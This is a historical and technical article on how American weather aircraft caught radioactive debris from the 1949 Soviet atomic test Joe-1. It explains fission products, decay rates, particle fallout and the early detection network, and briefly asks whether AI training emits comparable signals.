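# How airborne debris revealed the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, and whether AI development emits anything comparable

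## The first Soviet test and what a fission bomb leaves behind

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan. Five days later an American WB-29, a B-29 bomber converted for weather reconnaissance, landed in Alaska with a filter paper more radioactive than ordinary air could make it. Laboratories analyzed that paper and others like it for over two weeks, and on 23 September President Harry Truman announced that an atomic explosion had taken place in the Soviet Union. Burr (2009) shows from declassified files that American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. The Soviets called the device RDS-1, and the Americans called it Joe-1, after Joseph Stalin.

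### The test

Joe-1 was the ninth nuclear explosion in history and the first that the United States had not set off, as the historian Michael Gordin pointed out in a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010). The test took place at Semipalatinsk, in northeastern Kazakhstan. The Russian Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested* gives the timetable. The crew finished assembling the charge by three in the morning and spent the next three hours raising it to the top of a tower and connecting the detonators. Because of bad weather, they moved the firing forward from eight o'clock to seven. Twenty minutes after the blast, two lead-shielded tanks drove to the centre of the field to measure the radiation.

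The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Inaugural Soviet Nuclear Test* gives an estimated yield of 22 kilotons, equivalent to 22,000 tons of TNT and about the same as the bomb the United States had dropped on Nagasaki. The likeness was deliberate. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, the first question that Lavrentiy Beria, the secret-police chief who ran the Soviet project, put to an observer who had attended American tests in 1946 was whether the explosion had looked like the American ones.

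### Why Moscow said nothing

Burr, following David Holloway's history of the Soviet programme, writes that the Soviet leadership stayed silent because it did not want to give Washington a reason to speed up its own nuclear weapons work. Gordin goes further and argues that Moscow never planned to announce the test at all. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a symposium on Gordin's book about the episode, summarises his reasoning that giving an enemy such information went against every habit of Stalin's state. The Soviet Union also had little to boast of, since by Gordin's account it had only one bomb in August 1949 and used it in the test.

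Soviet conduct after Truman's announcement fits either explanation. The official news agency, TASS, did not admit to a test. Its statement, printed in the *Otago Daily Times* on 27 September 1949 (*Grave Doubts Held*, Papers Past), attributed the American evidence to blasting for power stations, mines, canals and roads. It added that the Soviet Union had possessed the secret of the atomic weapon since 1947. The Soviet government did not officially confirm the test until 1951.

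Stalin's own reasoning is much less certain. Gordin concedes in the symposium that Stalin did not write down the major decisions himself, and that his real views on the bomb "remain a cipher". The motive is therefore historians' reconstruction, though a plausible one. There is firmer evidence that Moscow did not know the United States had a system for detecting foreign tests, and so did not expect anyone to find radioactivity from the test over the Pacific. Burr thinks the announcement probably stunned the Politburo, which learned from spies at the British Embassy how the Americans had detected the test.

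### Fission and the two kinds of bomb

The nucleus of an atom consists of protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines the element, but the number of neutrons can vary, and atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes. Every uranium atom has 92 protons, but uranium-235 has 143 neutrons and uranium-238 has 146. The number in each name is the total of protons and neutrons. A few very heavy nuclei, above all uranium-235 and plutonium-239, readily split in two when a neutron strikes them, which is called fission. Each fission releases about fifty million times as much energy as burning one atom of carbon, along with two or three new neutrons that can split more nuclei. If enough of the material is close enough together, the number of fissions grows with each generation, and about eighty generations, which take roughly a millionth of a second, produce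 an explosion.

Uranium-235 is hard to obtain because it makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium and behaves chemically almost exactly like the rest, so separating it takes enormous plants. Once a state has enough of it, the bomb can be simple. A gun barrel fires one piece into another, and together they exceed the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction. The Hiroshima bomb worked this way.

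With plutonium, the hard part is building the bomb. Reactors make plutonium from common uranium-238, and because it is a different element from uranium, chemists can extract it from the used fuel. But reactor-made plutonium also contains an isotope, plutonium-240, that gives off stray neutrons. In a gun-type bomb, these neutrons start the chain reaction before the two pieces have fully come together, and the bomb fizzles. The Nagasaki bomb therefore used implosion, in which high explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium compress it within microseconds to a density at which it explodes. A heavy uranium shell around the plutonium, called the tamper, reflects neutrons back into the core and holds it together a moment longer.

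Joe-1 followed the design of the plutonium implosion bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, two spies at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, had each told Moscow that a gun-type plutonium bomb would not work and that implosion would. Gordin considers that fact crucial, but stresses that Soviet scientists took most of what they needed from published American sources and had to work out the implosion for themselves. The issue was still in dispute in 1993, when *The Khariton version*, by Smirnov and the bomb's chief designer, Khariton, rejected the claim that Soviet intelligence rather than Soviet physics produced the first bomb.

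### What remains after the explosion

The fragments of the split nuclei are called fission products. A nucleus can split in many ways, usually into unequal parts, so a bomb produces several hundred isotopes of some three dozen elements. Each kiloton of yield requires the fission of roughly 56 grams of material, so a 22-kiloton explosion splits about 1.2 kilograms. Nearly all of that mass remains as fission products, and about one gram is converted into the energy of the explosion. Several kilograms of plutonium do not split and turn to vapour along with the tamper.

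Fission products are radioactive because they have the neutron-to-proton ratio of the heavy nucleus that split, which is too high for nuclei of their size to be stable. They lower it by beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and the nucleus emits a fast electron, called a beta particle, that a few millimetres of metal will stop. This moves the atom one place further along the periodic table. The new nucleus often releases its remaining excess energy as gamma radiation, a very energetic form of light that can pass through centimetres of metal. Most fragments go through several beta decays before they become stable.

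No one can predict when a particular atom will decay, but large numbers of atoms decay at a predictable rate. The half-life of an isotope is the time in which half its atoms decay. After a time t, the fraction left of an isotope with half-life T is (1/2)^(t/T), whatever the weather, temperature or chemical form. The table applies this formula to one isotope of each of four elements that chemists later separated from the American filter papers.

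| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 5 days | Left after 25 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molybdenum-99 | 2.75 days | 28% | 0.2% |
| Barium-140 | 12.8 days | 76% | 26% |
| Zirconium-95 | 64 days | 95% | 76% |
| Cerium-144 | 285 days | 99% | 94% |

The first radioactive filter paper came five days after Joe-1, and Truman announced the test 25 days after the explosion. Fission creates radioactive molybdenum and zirconium in known proportions, and the molybdenum decays much faster. The ratio between them therefore changes from day to day, and a chemist can use it to calculate when the fission happened. Weight for weight, isotopes with half-lives of days to months give a distant observer the best evidence. Those that last seconds are gone before an aircraft can reach them, and those that last centuries decay so slowly that a small sample hardly registers.

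A Geiger counter, a tube of gas with a high-voltage wire down the middle, first registered the debris. A beta particle that enters the tube knocks electrons off the gas atoms. The voltage drives these electrons towards the wire so hard that they knock off many more, producing a pulse of current. The operator reads the pulses as counts per minute. The tube misses many decays, including the great majority of gamma rays. Every pulse is the same size whatever caused it, so the counter cannot distinguish barium from molybdenum, or either from the natural radioactivity always present in the air. A high count was therefore only a reason to look further. The CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), dated 9 September, put an atomic explosion in Asia first among the possible causes, but it also listed volcanoes and gases from the American plutonium works at Hanford.

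To learn more than they could from the count, chemists had to dissolve the filters, separate the elements and time the decay of each. This analysis can also show what kind of bomb exploded. Unsplit plutonium in the debris points to a plutonium core. The proportions of fission products also depend on the fuel, and plutonium-239 yields ruthenium-106 about ten times as often as uranium-235 does. American analysts concluded from Joe-1's debris that the bomb had a plutonium core and a uranium tamper.

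### The seismograph story

Some popular accounts get the detection wrong. *President Truman announces Soviets have exploded a nuclear device* (HISTORY.com editors, 2009, last updated January 2025) says that on 3 September American scientists recorded seismic activity from an underground nuclear test. Today I Found Out's *This Day in History* has the same story in much the same words. But the bomb stood on a tower, and the Soviet Union did not fire one underground until 1961. The date is also wrong. Seismic waves cross the planet in about twenty minutes, so a seismograph would have recorded Joe-1 on 29 August. The flight with the filter paper took place on 3 September.

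The United States did not have a complete seismic network for detecting atomic tests in 1949. Burr notes that a system combining seismic, acoustic and radiochemical methods came later, and Invention & Technology reports that both seismic and acoustic instruments had disappointed in trials at American tests the year before. A bomb on a tower releases most of its energy into the air and shakes the ground little. Analysts later re-examined the acoustic records and found weak signals from Joe-1 at two stations, which helped them fix the place and time more closely, but they had learned nothing useful from those records in September.

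The mistaken belief that seismographs detected the test probably dates from the first news reports. *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (Truman, 1949) gave no date, place or method, so reporters guessed. A United Press correspondent in Washington called the method a closely guarded secret but suggested refined seismic instruments, and the *Northern Advocate* in New Zealand printed his guess the next day (Papers Past, *Atomic Explosion Occurs in Russia*). Foreign broadcasters suggested spies, seismographs and radioactivity instruments, according to a CIA digest from that month, *Foreign Radio Reactions to the President's Statement About an Atomic Explosion*. Within days, the British scientist A. M. Low rejected the seismograph theory in the same Otago newspaper report that carried the TASS text. He said that detecting radiation was simpler and that an instrument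 the size of a fountain pen could do it. He was right that the evidence was radioactive, but he greatly underestimated the equipment needed.

The error matters because Joe-1 went off in the open air, which let the Americans detect it. As Gordin told the Carnegie Council, filtering the atmosphere does not work when the bomb goes off underground.

### Two questions

A signature is a physical trace of an activity that an outside observer can measure. Many signatures result from carelessness, and a careful state can suppress them. The debris of Joe-1, the first Soviet test, was an unavoidable signature, meaning that the explosion itself produced it, it reached outsiders beyond the site, they could distinguish it from radioactivity with other causes, and it lasted long enough to collect. What made the debris unavoidable, when the Soviet government controlled the test site and everything published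 about the test?

The second question concerns AI, which states now watch with some of the same unease. Developers produce an advanced AI model in a training run, in which large numbers of chips process data inside a guarded building, often for months. The question is whether training or later use of the model emits anything that a rival state could detect without permission, and what such a signal would show.

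## What made the debris unavoidable

An unavoidable signature meets five conditions: the activity produces it, it leaves the site, it reaches observers abroad, they can distinguish it from traces with other causes, and it lasts long enough to collect. Nobody drew up such a list in 1949, but it is useful because a secretive state has to break only one condition to stay hidden. The Soviet government could not change what fission produces or how fast the products decay, but it did choose where to place the bomb, and the other conditions depended largely on that choice.

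### What 22 kilotons had to produce

When a nucleus splits, the two fragments repel each other electrically and fly apart at great speed. Most of the explosion's energy starts as the motion of these fragments, which are the fission products, so no bomb design can release that energy without producing them.

The number of fissions follows from the yield. Each fission adds about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules to the explosion and a kiloton is 4.2 × 10¹² joules, so each kiloton requires about 1.4 × 10²³ fissions. Joe-1, at 22 kilotons, required about 3 × 10²⁴ fissions, each of which left two fragments. A weaker bomb would have produced fewer fragments, but the number per kiloton is nearly the same whatever the fuel.

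### How the debris left the site

No outsider watched Joe-1's cloud rise, so the best evidence comes from three bombs, X-Ray, Yoke and Zebra, that the United States exploded in April and May 1948 at Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll. The Air Force used the tests to try out ways of detecting a foreign explosion. Its *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam, Volume II* (1948) describes the clouds, their particles and the winds that carried them away.

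All three bombs stood on steel towers about 200 feet high, weighing some 50 tons each. A fission explosion vaporises the bomb and much of what stands next to it. As the fireball cools, the vapour condenses into droplets, which harden with fission products inside them or stuck to their surface. Tracerlab, a Boston company under contract to the Air Force, isolated radioactive particles from the 1948 filter papers. Nearly all were spheres, as this process would produce, and the particles consisted largely of iron, presumably from the towers. Joe-1 also stood on a tower, so it had a similar supply of metal to carry its fission products.

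The fireball rises because it is hotter and therefore lighter than the air around it. It cools as it climbs and expands, but in the lower atmosphere the surrounding air also gets colder with height, so the cloud stays buoyant. At the tropopause, the boundary with the stratosphere, the air stops getting colder and the cloud soon loses its lift. The Eniwetok clouds took 10 to 15 minutes to reach their full height. Those from the X-Ray and Yoke tests, at roughly 38 and 48 kilotons, rose to the base of the stratosphere, about 55,000 feet up in the tropics.

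Zebra, with a yield of about 19 kilotons, is the closest match for Joe-1. The main part of its cloud stopped at about 28,000 feet, and a thin finger of debris reached 33,000. These heights are estimates, because observers on ships measured the angle to the cloud top and used the winds to work out how far away it was. Balloon instruments suggested that some debris had gone as high as 40,000 feet. The tropopause is also lower over Kazakhstan than over Eniwetok. A height of around 30,000 feet is therefore a reasonable guess for Joe-1, and debris at that height would have been far above anything the guards at Semipalatinsk could control.

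Not all of the debris travelled far. When a bomb explodes on a tower, the fireball is close enough to the ground to suck up soil, and the heavier grains fall back within hours, carrying fission products with them. Perhaps half the radioactivity comes down near the site or up to a few hundred kilometres downwind. A bomb that bursts high in the air leaves hardly any of this local fallout. Using a tower therefore kept more of the debris inside the Soviet Union than an airdrop would have, but not nearly enough to hide the test.

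### Settling and wind

The particles left in the cloud also fall, but slowly. A small particle quickly reaches the speed at which air drag balances its weight. For a sphere, Stokes's law gives that speed as v = 2r²ρg/9μ, where r is the radius, ρ the density, g the acceleration due to gravity and μ the viscosity of the air. Because the radius is squared, a particle ten times as wide falls a hundred times as fast. The table applies the formula to particles in still air at ground level, using the density of 3.6 grams per cubic centimetre that the U.S. Air Force assumed for its iron-rich particles. A micron is a thousandth of a millimetre.

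| Radius of particle | Fall in one day | Time to fall 30,000 feet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 micron | 120 feet | 8 months |
| 5 microns | 3,100 feet | 10 days |
| 10 microns | 12,000 feet | 2½ days |
| 20 microns | 49,000 feet | 15 hours |

The particles from the 1948 tests had radii of about 1 to 20 microns, so the smallest could stay up for months while the largest came down within a day. The sample was poor. Tracerlab found the particles by laying the papers on photographic film and looking under a microscope wherever a dark spot appeared. It did this one to two and a half years after the tests, by which time chemists had already dissolved many of the most interesting papers.

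The wind records provide a separate check. The distance a particle travelled and the time it took give its average speed. If the wind at the altitude where a filter caught the particle was slower than that, the particle must have spent part of the journey higher up, in faster air, and then fallen. Weather Bureau meteorologists applied this reasoning to the Yoke cloud, which drifted from Eniwetok towards a line of flights south of Hawaii. They calculated that the first particles to reach the line at 30,000 feet had started at 48,300 feet and travelled some 2,350 nautical miles in 40 hours, at an average of 59 knots, so they fell at about 11,000 feet a day.

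For debris that the filters caught, the calculated fall rates ran from about 1,100 to 16,800 feet a day. By Stokes's law, those speeds correspond to radii of roughly 3 to 12 microns, well inside the range that Tracerlab saw under the microscope. The meteorologists also reported full agreement between their predicted arrival times and the filter results for Yoke, but that was an easier test to pass. Several of the early flights did not cover the whole line, and the earliest positive filter in their list for 30,000 feet came 53 hours after the explosion, so many forecasts, including one of 40 hours, would be consistent with the results.

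At Eniwetok, the trade winds carried debris west below about 22,000 feet, and above that level it went east. Aircraft were still finding the eastbound part of the X-Ray cloud at Tripoli, in Libya, half-way round the world. Kazakhstan lies further north, where the prevailing winds are westerly from low levels up to the stratosphere, so most of Joe-1's debris would have headed for the Pacific whatever its height. The sea east of Kamchatka is about 5,300 kilometres from Semipalatinsk. To get there in five days, the debris had to average 45 kilometres an hour, or 24 knots, less than half the speed of the fastest Yoke particles.

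The estimated height of the debris also matches the height of the aircraft. If Joe-1's cloud reached 33,000 feet, as Zebra's did, a particle with a radius of 5 microns would have sunk to about 18,000 feet by the fifth day. The aircraft carrying the first successful filter paper was flying at that height, according to Northrup and Rock, two scientists in the Air Force's detection programme who later wrote an account of the case. Air also moves up and down, so the match proves little by itself, but it does show that the debris and the aircraft could have met without anything unusual happening.

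### How much was left after five days

Fission debris is a mixture of isotopes, so it has no single half-life. Short-lived isotopes give off most of the radiation at first. As they decay, long-lived isotopes make up more of the mixture, and its activity falls more slowly. From about half an hour to half a year after an explosion, the total activity is roughly proportional to t^−1.2, where t is the time since the fissions. This means the activity falls to about a tenth each time the debris becomes seven times as old. The rule is named after the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, who published their analysis of it in 1948.

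A standard version of the rule gives 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ × t^−1.2 beta decays per second for each original fission, where t is the number of days since the explosion. At five days the rate is 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ per fission, so Joe-1's 3 × 10²⁴ fissions give about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ decays per second. By then the debris had lost more than 99 per cent of the activity it had an hour after the explosion, but it was still as radioactive as 46 tonnes of radium.

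Suppose all the debris had spread evenly through a block of air 5,000 kilometres long, 1,000 kilometres wide and 10 kilometres deep, a volume of 5 × 10¹⁶ cubic metres. Each cubic metre would contain enough debris to produce about 34 decays per second. The filter units of 1948 drew about 13 cubic metres of air a minute through each paper. In three hours, a paper would have filtered about 2,300 cubic metres and collected enough debris to produce nearly five million decays a minute.

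The actual filter paper, after three hours in the air between Japan and Alaska, gave 85 counts per minute, so the estimate is too high by a factor of more than 50,000. A Geiger counter misses many of the decays, which might explain a factor of ten or so. Local fallout might explain another factor of two, and rain would have washed out some more. That leaves a factor of a few thousand, most likely because debris does not mix evenly and the aircraft probably passed through only the edge of the cloud.

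The debris clouds sampled in 1948 tended to form thin horizontal layers with concentrated cores, so whether a flight found anything could depend on a few thousand feet of altitude. South of Hawaii, one aircraft flew level at about 21,000 feet, climbed to 30,000 and then flew level again. The papers it exposed on the two level stretches collected almost nothing, but the pair it exposed during the climb were highly radioactive because the aircraft had passed through a core of the Zebra cloud.

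An explosion like Joe-1 leaves so much radioactivity in the air that an aircraft can miss nearly all of it and still collect a measurable amount. But the margin on that particular filter paper was thin. A small test would have released debris just as unavoidably, though the debris would have been much easier to miss. If the aircraft had caught the same fraction of the debris from a one-kiloton bomb, the paper would have shown about 4 counts per minute. Nobody would have noticed, since readings from clean air before the first 1948 test had a standard deviation of 6 to 16 counts per minute, depending on the station. The cloud from a weaker bomb would also not have risen as high.

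### Telling it apart from other radioactivity

Air is naturally radioactive, mainly because radon gas seeps out of the ground and decays into solid atoms that cling to dust. This misled the U.S. Air Force in 1948, when some filter papers were clearly radioactive although they had flown where no debris from Eniwetok could have arrived. The Air Force later noticed that all of these papers had been exposed at low altitude over land, or while the aircraft was climbing or descending near it, and that ground crews had measured them within five hours. The source was probably lead-214, a product of radon with a half-life of 27 minutes. A second measurement would have revealed the rapid decay, but the crews had counted nearly every paper only once.

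According to the U.S. Air Force's *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam Vol 1* (1948), waiting until four hours after the flight to start the count was usually enough to separate fission products from natural activity. In four hours, natural lead-214 falls to about a five-hundredth of its original amount, while five-day-old fission debris loses only about 4 per cent of its activity. Joe-1's debris decayed slowly enough to remain detectable after crossing half of Asia, and this slow decay also helped to identify it.

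Debris from earlier bombs is harder to exclude because it consists of the same isotopes. The three explosions at Eniwetok came only about two weeks apart, and at 10,000 feet the Air Force could not detect the Zebra cloud against the debris left by Yoke. Joe-1 came more than fifteen months after Zebra, the last explosion before it, and by the summer of 1949 the remaining debris was old and thinly spread. On 9 September the CIA reported that several samples had greatly exceeded the normal level and that nobody had seen such a high concentration since the Eniwetok tests. A few years later, with several countries testing in the open air, a new cloud would have been much harder to identify.

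The discovery of fission products ruled out volcanoes, one of the other causes the CIA listed, because eruptions do not split atoms. The plutonium works at Hanford was harder to rule out, since its reactors made the same isotopes. But a reactor makes them over months, so its waste mixes old and new atoms, while a bomb makes them all at once. If several pairs of isotopes with different half-lives all give the same formation date, the source was almost certainly an explosion.

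Wind makes it harder to tell where that explosion took place. As a trial, the Air Force gave Weather Bureau meteorologists the positions where aircraft had found debris from the X-Ray test and asked them to trace it back to its source without being told when or where the test took place. They soon guessed the place from other information, which weakened the trial. Some of their reconstructed paths ended too far north. The best one assumed a delay of about a day, to allow for particles that had fallen from one wind into another. But they had found that delay by trying several, and they warned that it would not work in other cases. The summary volume of the U.S. Air Force report nevertheless says that the three explosions were located with "surprising accuracy". The meteorologists concluded, more modestly and with better support, that winds give an approximate location and that a precise one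 needs many more measurements.

### Physics, circumstance and effort

The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, writes that an atmospheric test "would inevitably create" radioactive debris. This is correct, but only the creation of the debris is inevitable. The physics of a fission explosion guarantees fission products, and no government can prevent that. Whether they escape into the air depends on the circumstances of the explosion, and finding them takes effort.

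Circumstance includes everything the Soviet government could have arranged differently. The bomb stood in the open rather than in a deep shaft. Rain over Siberia could have brought down much of the debris before it reached the coast. Distance gave little protection, even though Semipalatinsk lies deep inside the continent. Debris that can travel from Eniwetok to Tripoli can leave any country on Earth, and foreign aircraft may collect it over the open ocean without permission.

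Without aircraft, however, the debris could have crossed the Pacific undetected. During the 1948 tests, counters on the ground could not detect the clouds beyond about 600 miles, because so little radioactive material reaches the ground farther out. A laboratory in Japan or Alaska with the best counters of the day would probably have recorded nothing unusual as Joe-1's cloud passed overhead.

The Air Force also had not shown that its aircraft would catch a surprise test. The 1948 report concluded that airborne filters worked when observers knew the time and place of the explosion in advance, the cloud rose high enough, enough aircraft were ready in the right positions, and weather reports covered the route. In August 1949 the Americans knew neither the time nor the place. To find the debris, they relied on weather aircraft that carried filter papers on their regular routes, whether or not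 anyone expected a bomb.

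## Building a system to catch the debris

In the spring of 1947 the United States had no routine way to detect a foreign atomic explosion. If the Soviet Union had tested a bomb then, the debris would have drifted out over the Pacific as it did in 1949, and almost certainly nobody would have caught it. Building a system to catch it took two years. For much of that time, some of the country's leading scientists doubted that the system could work, and the board that controlled the research money kept cutting the project's budget.

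### Who should watch for a test

The idea dated back to at least September 1946, when General Hoyt Vandenberg, head of the Central Intelligence Group, the forerunner of the CIA, wrote to General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime programme to build the American bomb. Vandenberg wanted a continuous watch on the atmosphere for signs of foreign explosions. He asked Groves which instruments to use and requested data from that summer's American tests at Bikini, where crews had tried air sampling from modified B-29s and several other methods without clear results. According to Northrup and Rock, Groves did not reply in writing until the end of December. He considered the project feasible, but neither the instruments nor the procedures were ready, and he thought a military agency should run it.

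In April 1947 Lewis Strauss asked what anyone was doing to detect a Soviet test, and learned that nobody was doing anything. Strauss, a former Wall Street banker, had just joined the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the American bomb programme. There seemed to be plenty of time. According to Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, Groves and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer both believed that the Soviet Union was still a decade from building a bomb.

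The intelligence group looked into the matter, and in June its new director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, estimated that a working system would take two years. He suggested starting air-sampling flights at once, to learn what normal radioactivity looked like and perhaps to detect a bomb if one went off before the system was ready. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, replied that a two-year wait was neither acceptable nor realistic. Hillenkoetter's estimate was about right. The flights that found Joe-1 became routine in the spring of 1949, and they were still a stopgap then.

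Strauss also went to James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, who at first refused to believe him. According to Invention & Technology, Forrestal said, "Hell! We must be doing it!" and learned otherwise after a few telephone calls. Strauss then told him that if the armed services would not do the job, the Commission would have to ask Congress for aircraft and pilots, and Congress would discover that nobody had been watching. Forrestal passed the problem to Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff.

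On 16 September 1947 Eisenhower made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world, and for collecting and analysing the scientific data this required. Two days later they became the independent U.S. Air Force, which kept the assignment. Under the directive, they were to use existing people and equipment as far as possible, from inside and outside the military. Northrup and Rock note that the directive provided no money and gave the work no priority, so the new service had to fight for both.

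Historians disagree about when the Air Force created AFOAT-1, the secret office that ran the system. Friedman and colleagues give December 1947 and the National Security Archive gives late 1947, but Burr, in *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System [AEDS]*, gives August 1948. The office probably started work in the winter of 1947–48 and took the name AFOAT-1 the following summer. The U.S. Air Force records that Major General Albert Hegenberger arrived on 14 December 1947 to organise the detection programme, and that a small staff formed around him under the name AFMSW-1. Northrup and Rock describe AFOAT-1 as newly organised in August 1948, when it began routine surveillance.

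### The case against collecting debris

Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the American bomb, thought the plan would fail and, according to Invention & Technology, called the programme nonsense. He believed that a bomb exploded high in the air would leave particles too few and too small to detect. In December 1947 an advisory panel he chaired expressed "grave doubts" that suitable techniques existed or could exist. Participants at a meeting with the Air Force in March 1948 agreed that only seismic detection had promise, and then only for explosions on the ground.

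Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of the Boston company Tracerlab, attended the same meeting and stayed up most of the night calculating. He concluded that the vaporised bomb would have to condense as it cooled, and that the droplets could grow large enough for a filter to catch, even after a burst at high altitude. Edward Teller and a chemist from Los Alamos looked over his figures the next day and found them promising. Loose atoms might have clung to natural dust anyway, as the decay products of radon do.

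Henriques had a commercial interest in being right. Tracerlab had been making radiation instruments since 1946. In January 1948 one of its engineers heard, on a repair visit to an Army laboratory in New Jersey, that the Army was about to buy many of them. The purpose was secret, but Henriques and the company's sales manager worked it out by chatting with the staff, then offered to supply people as well as equipment. The Air Force hired the company to train the operators and analyse the samples. The coming tests at Eniwetok would show whether Henriques or Oppenheimer was right.

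### Operation Fitzwilliam

Operation Sandstone was a series of three weapons tests at Eniwetok in April and May 1948. The Air Force joined too late to change the tests and had about six weeks to prepare. With so little time to choose among detection methods, it tried nearly all of them in Operation Fitzwilliam. Army, Navy and Air Force teams set out microphones, seismographs, radiation counters, magnetometers and instruments for observing the upper atmosphere. The plan also called for about 50 weather aircraft, fitted to carry filters, to fly from nine bases.

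| Method | Result in 1948 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic | Signals at up to 1,000 to 1,700 miles | Poor understanding of how sound travels through the upper atmosphere |
| Seismic | Signals only within about 500 miles | Little energy from an air burst enters the ground |
| Ground radiation counters | Detection to about 600 miles | Too little debris near the ground, and no sample to analyse |
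| Airborne filters | Debris half-way round the world | The aircraft has to fly through the cloud |
| Rainwater | Fission products in the water | The cloud has to pass overhead while it is raining |

The acoustic teams were listening for a pressure wave far too low for human hearing, with more than ten seconds between peaks. Wind was the main source of interference, because gusts also change the pressure at a microphone. The Naval Ordnance Laboratory reduced this noise by connecting each microphone to a network of pipes with many openings spread over the ground. Gusts at different openings are largely unrelated and tend to cancel out, while a wave two miles long reaches all the openings at almost the same moment. The ratio of signal to wind noise grows with the square root of the number of openings, so 12 openings should make it more than three times as high as a single opening would, and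 100 openings ten times.

A range of 1,700 miles was still not enough. The Army's acoustic network stretched from Kyoto to Frankfurt, and both cities are about 3,000 miles from Semipalatinsk. The Air Force could not know where the Soviet Union would test, but a test at any site deep in the interior would be hard for the microphones to detect.

The seismographs did worse. They recorded signals that had travelled at the speed of sound in water, so the explosions had shaken the sea more than the rock. The U.S. Air Force concluded that existing instruments could not detect an air burst at long range. They would be useful for underground or underwater explosions, although nobody yet knew how to tell such an explosion from a small earthquake.

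Ground counters had the widest coverage. Friedman and colleagues, who worked on them at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, recall that about 75 were running before the tests, from Panama to the Aleutian Islands. To keep the project secret, several well-known physicists ran the counters at home. Victor Neher, a physicist at Caltech, hauled a 400-pound counter up to his attic, and John Tate, who edited *The Physical Review*, kept another behind his house. Many of the counters turned out to be badly placed for the prevailing winds, and by September 1948 the laboratory had decided to use only those at naval stations.

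Filters could detect debris at about a thousandth of the concentration that a counter in the open air needed, because they gathered radioactive particles from a large volume of air onto one sheet of paper. They also provided a sample to analyse. A microphone or ground counter could register that something had happened, but the U.S. Air Force considered radiochemical study of a sample the only unquestionable proof of an atomic explosion. Rainwater could also supply a sample, but only where it rained, whereas an aircraft could carry a filter to the cloud.

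Fitzwilliam settled the argument about particles in Henriques's favour, but it showed much less about how a permanent network should work. Its planners had treated each method as a complete system and given little thought to combining them. Early pessimism about filters also left few aircraft for the filter flights, and for the first explosion the crews concentrated on finding the cloud rather than mapping it.

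### The filter and the counter

The filter unit sat under the rear fuselage of the B-29, in place of a gun turret. It had two sides, each holding an 8-by-18-inch sheet of a paper that the Army's Chemical Warfare Service used. The aircraft's speed drove about 450 cubic feet of air a minute through each sheet, so the unit needed no pump. Later tests showed that the paper stopped about 85 per cent of the radioactive particles of the sizes found in 1948.

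After the flight, ground crews wrapped the paper round a thin-walled Geiger tube in a lead housing, so that most of the sheet lay close to the counter. They had to wait at least four hours first, to let the natural radioactivity from radon decay. The expected reading, in counts per minute, is

60 × c × Q × t × f × g

where c is the concentration of debris in decays per second per cubic metre, Q the airflow in cubic metres a minute, t the exposure in minutes, f the fraction of particles that the paper stops and g the fraction of decays that the counter registers. For a three-hour exposure to Joe-1's debris, evenly mixed at 34 decays per second per cubic metre, and a counter that registered one decay in ten, the formula gives about 400,000 counts per minute.

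Real debris is far patchier, so the figure mainly shows how little of it the system needed. In August 1949 the Air Force treated 50 counts per minute as grounds for an alert. By the same formula, air with about one eight-thousandth of the evenly mixed concentration would produce that count. This margin made it reasonable to search an ocean with a handful of aircraft.

The readings were rough, however. According to the U.S. Air Force, readings from two papers exposed side by side on the same aircraft sometimes differed by a factor of ten, because the air inlets were not uniform and the flow was unsteady. The Air Force took the higher reading as the better guide. Geiger tubes also varied between stations. Most of the people handling the papers had little training, and many records of time and altitude were wrong or missing. Staff spent months checking the records against separate weather logs,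 which they could find for only about two-thirds of the flights. The 1949 equipment may also have differed a little, as Invention & Technology gives the papers' size as 9 by 22 inches.

### The interim network

Fitzwilliam's planners had arranged for some of the equipment to keep running after the tests. AFOAT-1 took over this temporary network in August 1948, and in October the Research and Development Board, which oversaw military science for the Defense Department, approved regular monitoring flights.

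Since the winds over the Soviet Union blow mainly from the west, the Air Force could fly back and forth along a north–south line and wait for debris to cross it, rather than search the whole Pacific. The cloud's length determined how often it had to fly. A cloud 1,000 nautical miles long, drifting at 24 knots, takes about 42 hours to cross a line, so a flight every two days could miss it. The cloud's width determined how much of the line each round of flights had to cover. Nobody could know either dimension before a test, and the 1948 report advised planning for unfavourable conditions.

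By the spring of 1949 the network was operating routinely. From April, a weather squadron at Eielson Air Force Base, near Fairbanks in Alaska, flew two missions a day, one to the North Pole and back and the other to Japan, returning the next day. These patrols and others further south covered the region from Guam to the Pole, with up to seven long-range flights every 48 hours. Northrup and Rock put the staff at about 1,300, including support staff. Many were stationed in the United States, ready to fly extra missions if a filter showed something.

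The aircrews did not know what they were looking for. They had been told only that the aircraft would be depressurised every three hours so that someone could replace the sheet of paper in its holder. The flights would also have looked ordinary to anyone watching, because the aircraft really were collecting weather data.

AFOAT-1 also had to decide how radioactive a filter paper should be before anyone acted on it. A low threshold would catch fainter clouds but produce more false alarms, in which a volcano or a variation in natural radioactivity was treated as a possible Soviet bomb. After the 1948 tests the office set the threshold for aircraft filters at 100 counts per minute. Some of the early alarms came from B-29s that kept returning with radioactive papers because they still carried dust from flying close to the Eniwetok explosions.

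On 1 August 1949, four weeks before Joe-1, AFOAT-1 drew on its experience to lower the alert threshold to 50 counts per minute. The first paper from the flight of 3 September gave 85, which would not have triggered an alert in July. Another paper from the same aircraft soon gave 153, which would have passed even the old threshold, so the change probably gained AFOAT-1 only a little time.

### The Navy's rainwater stations

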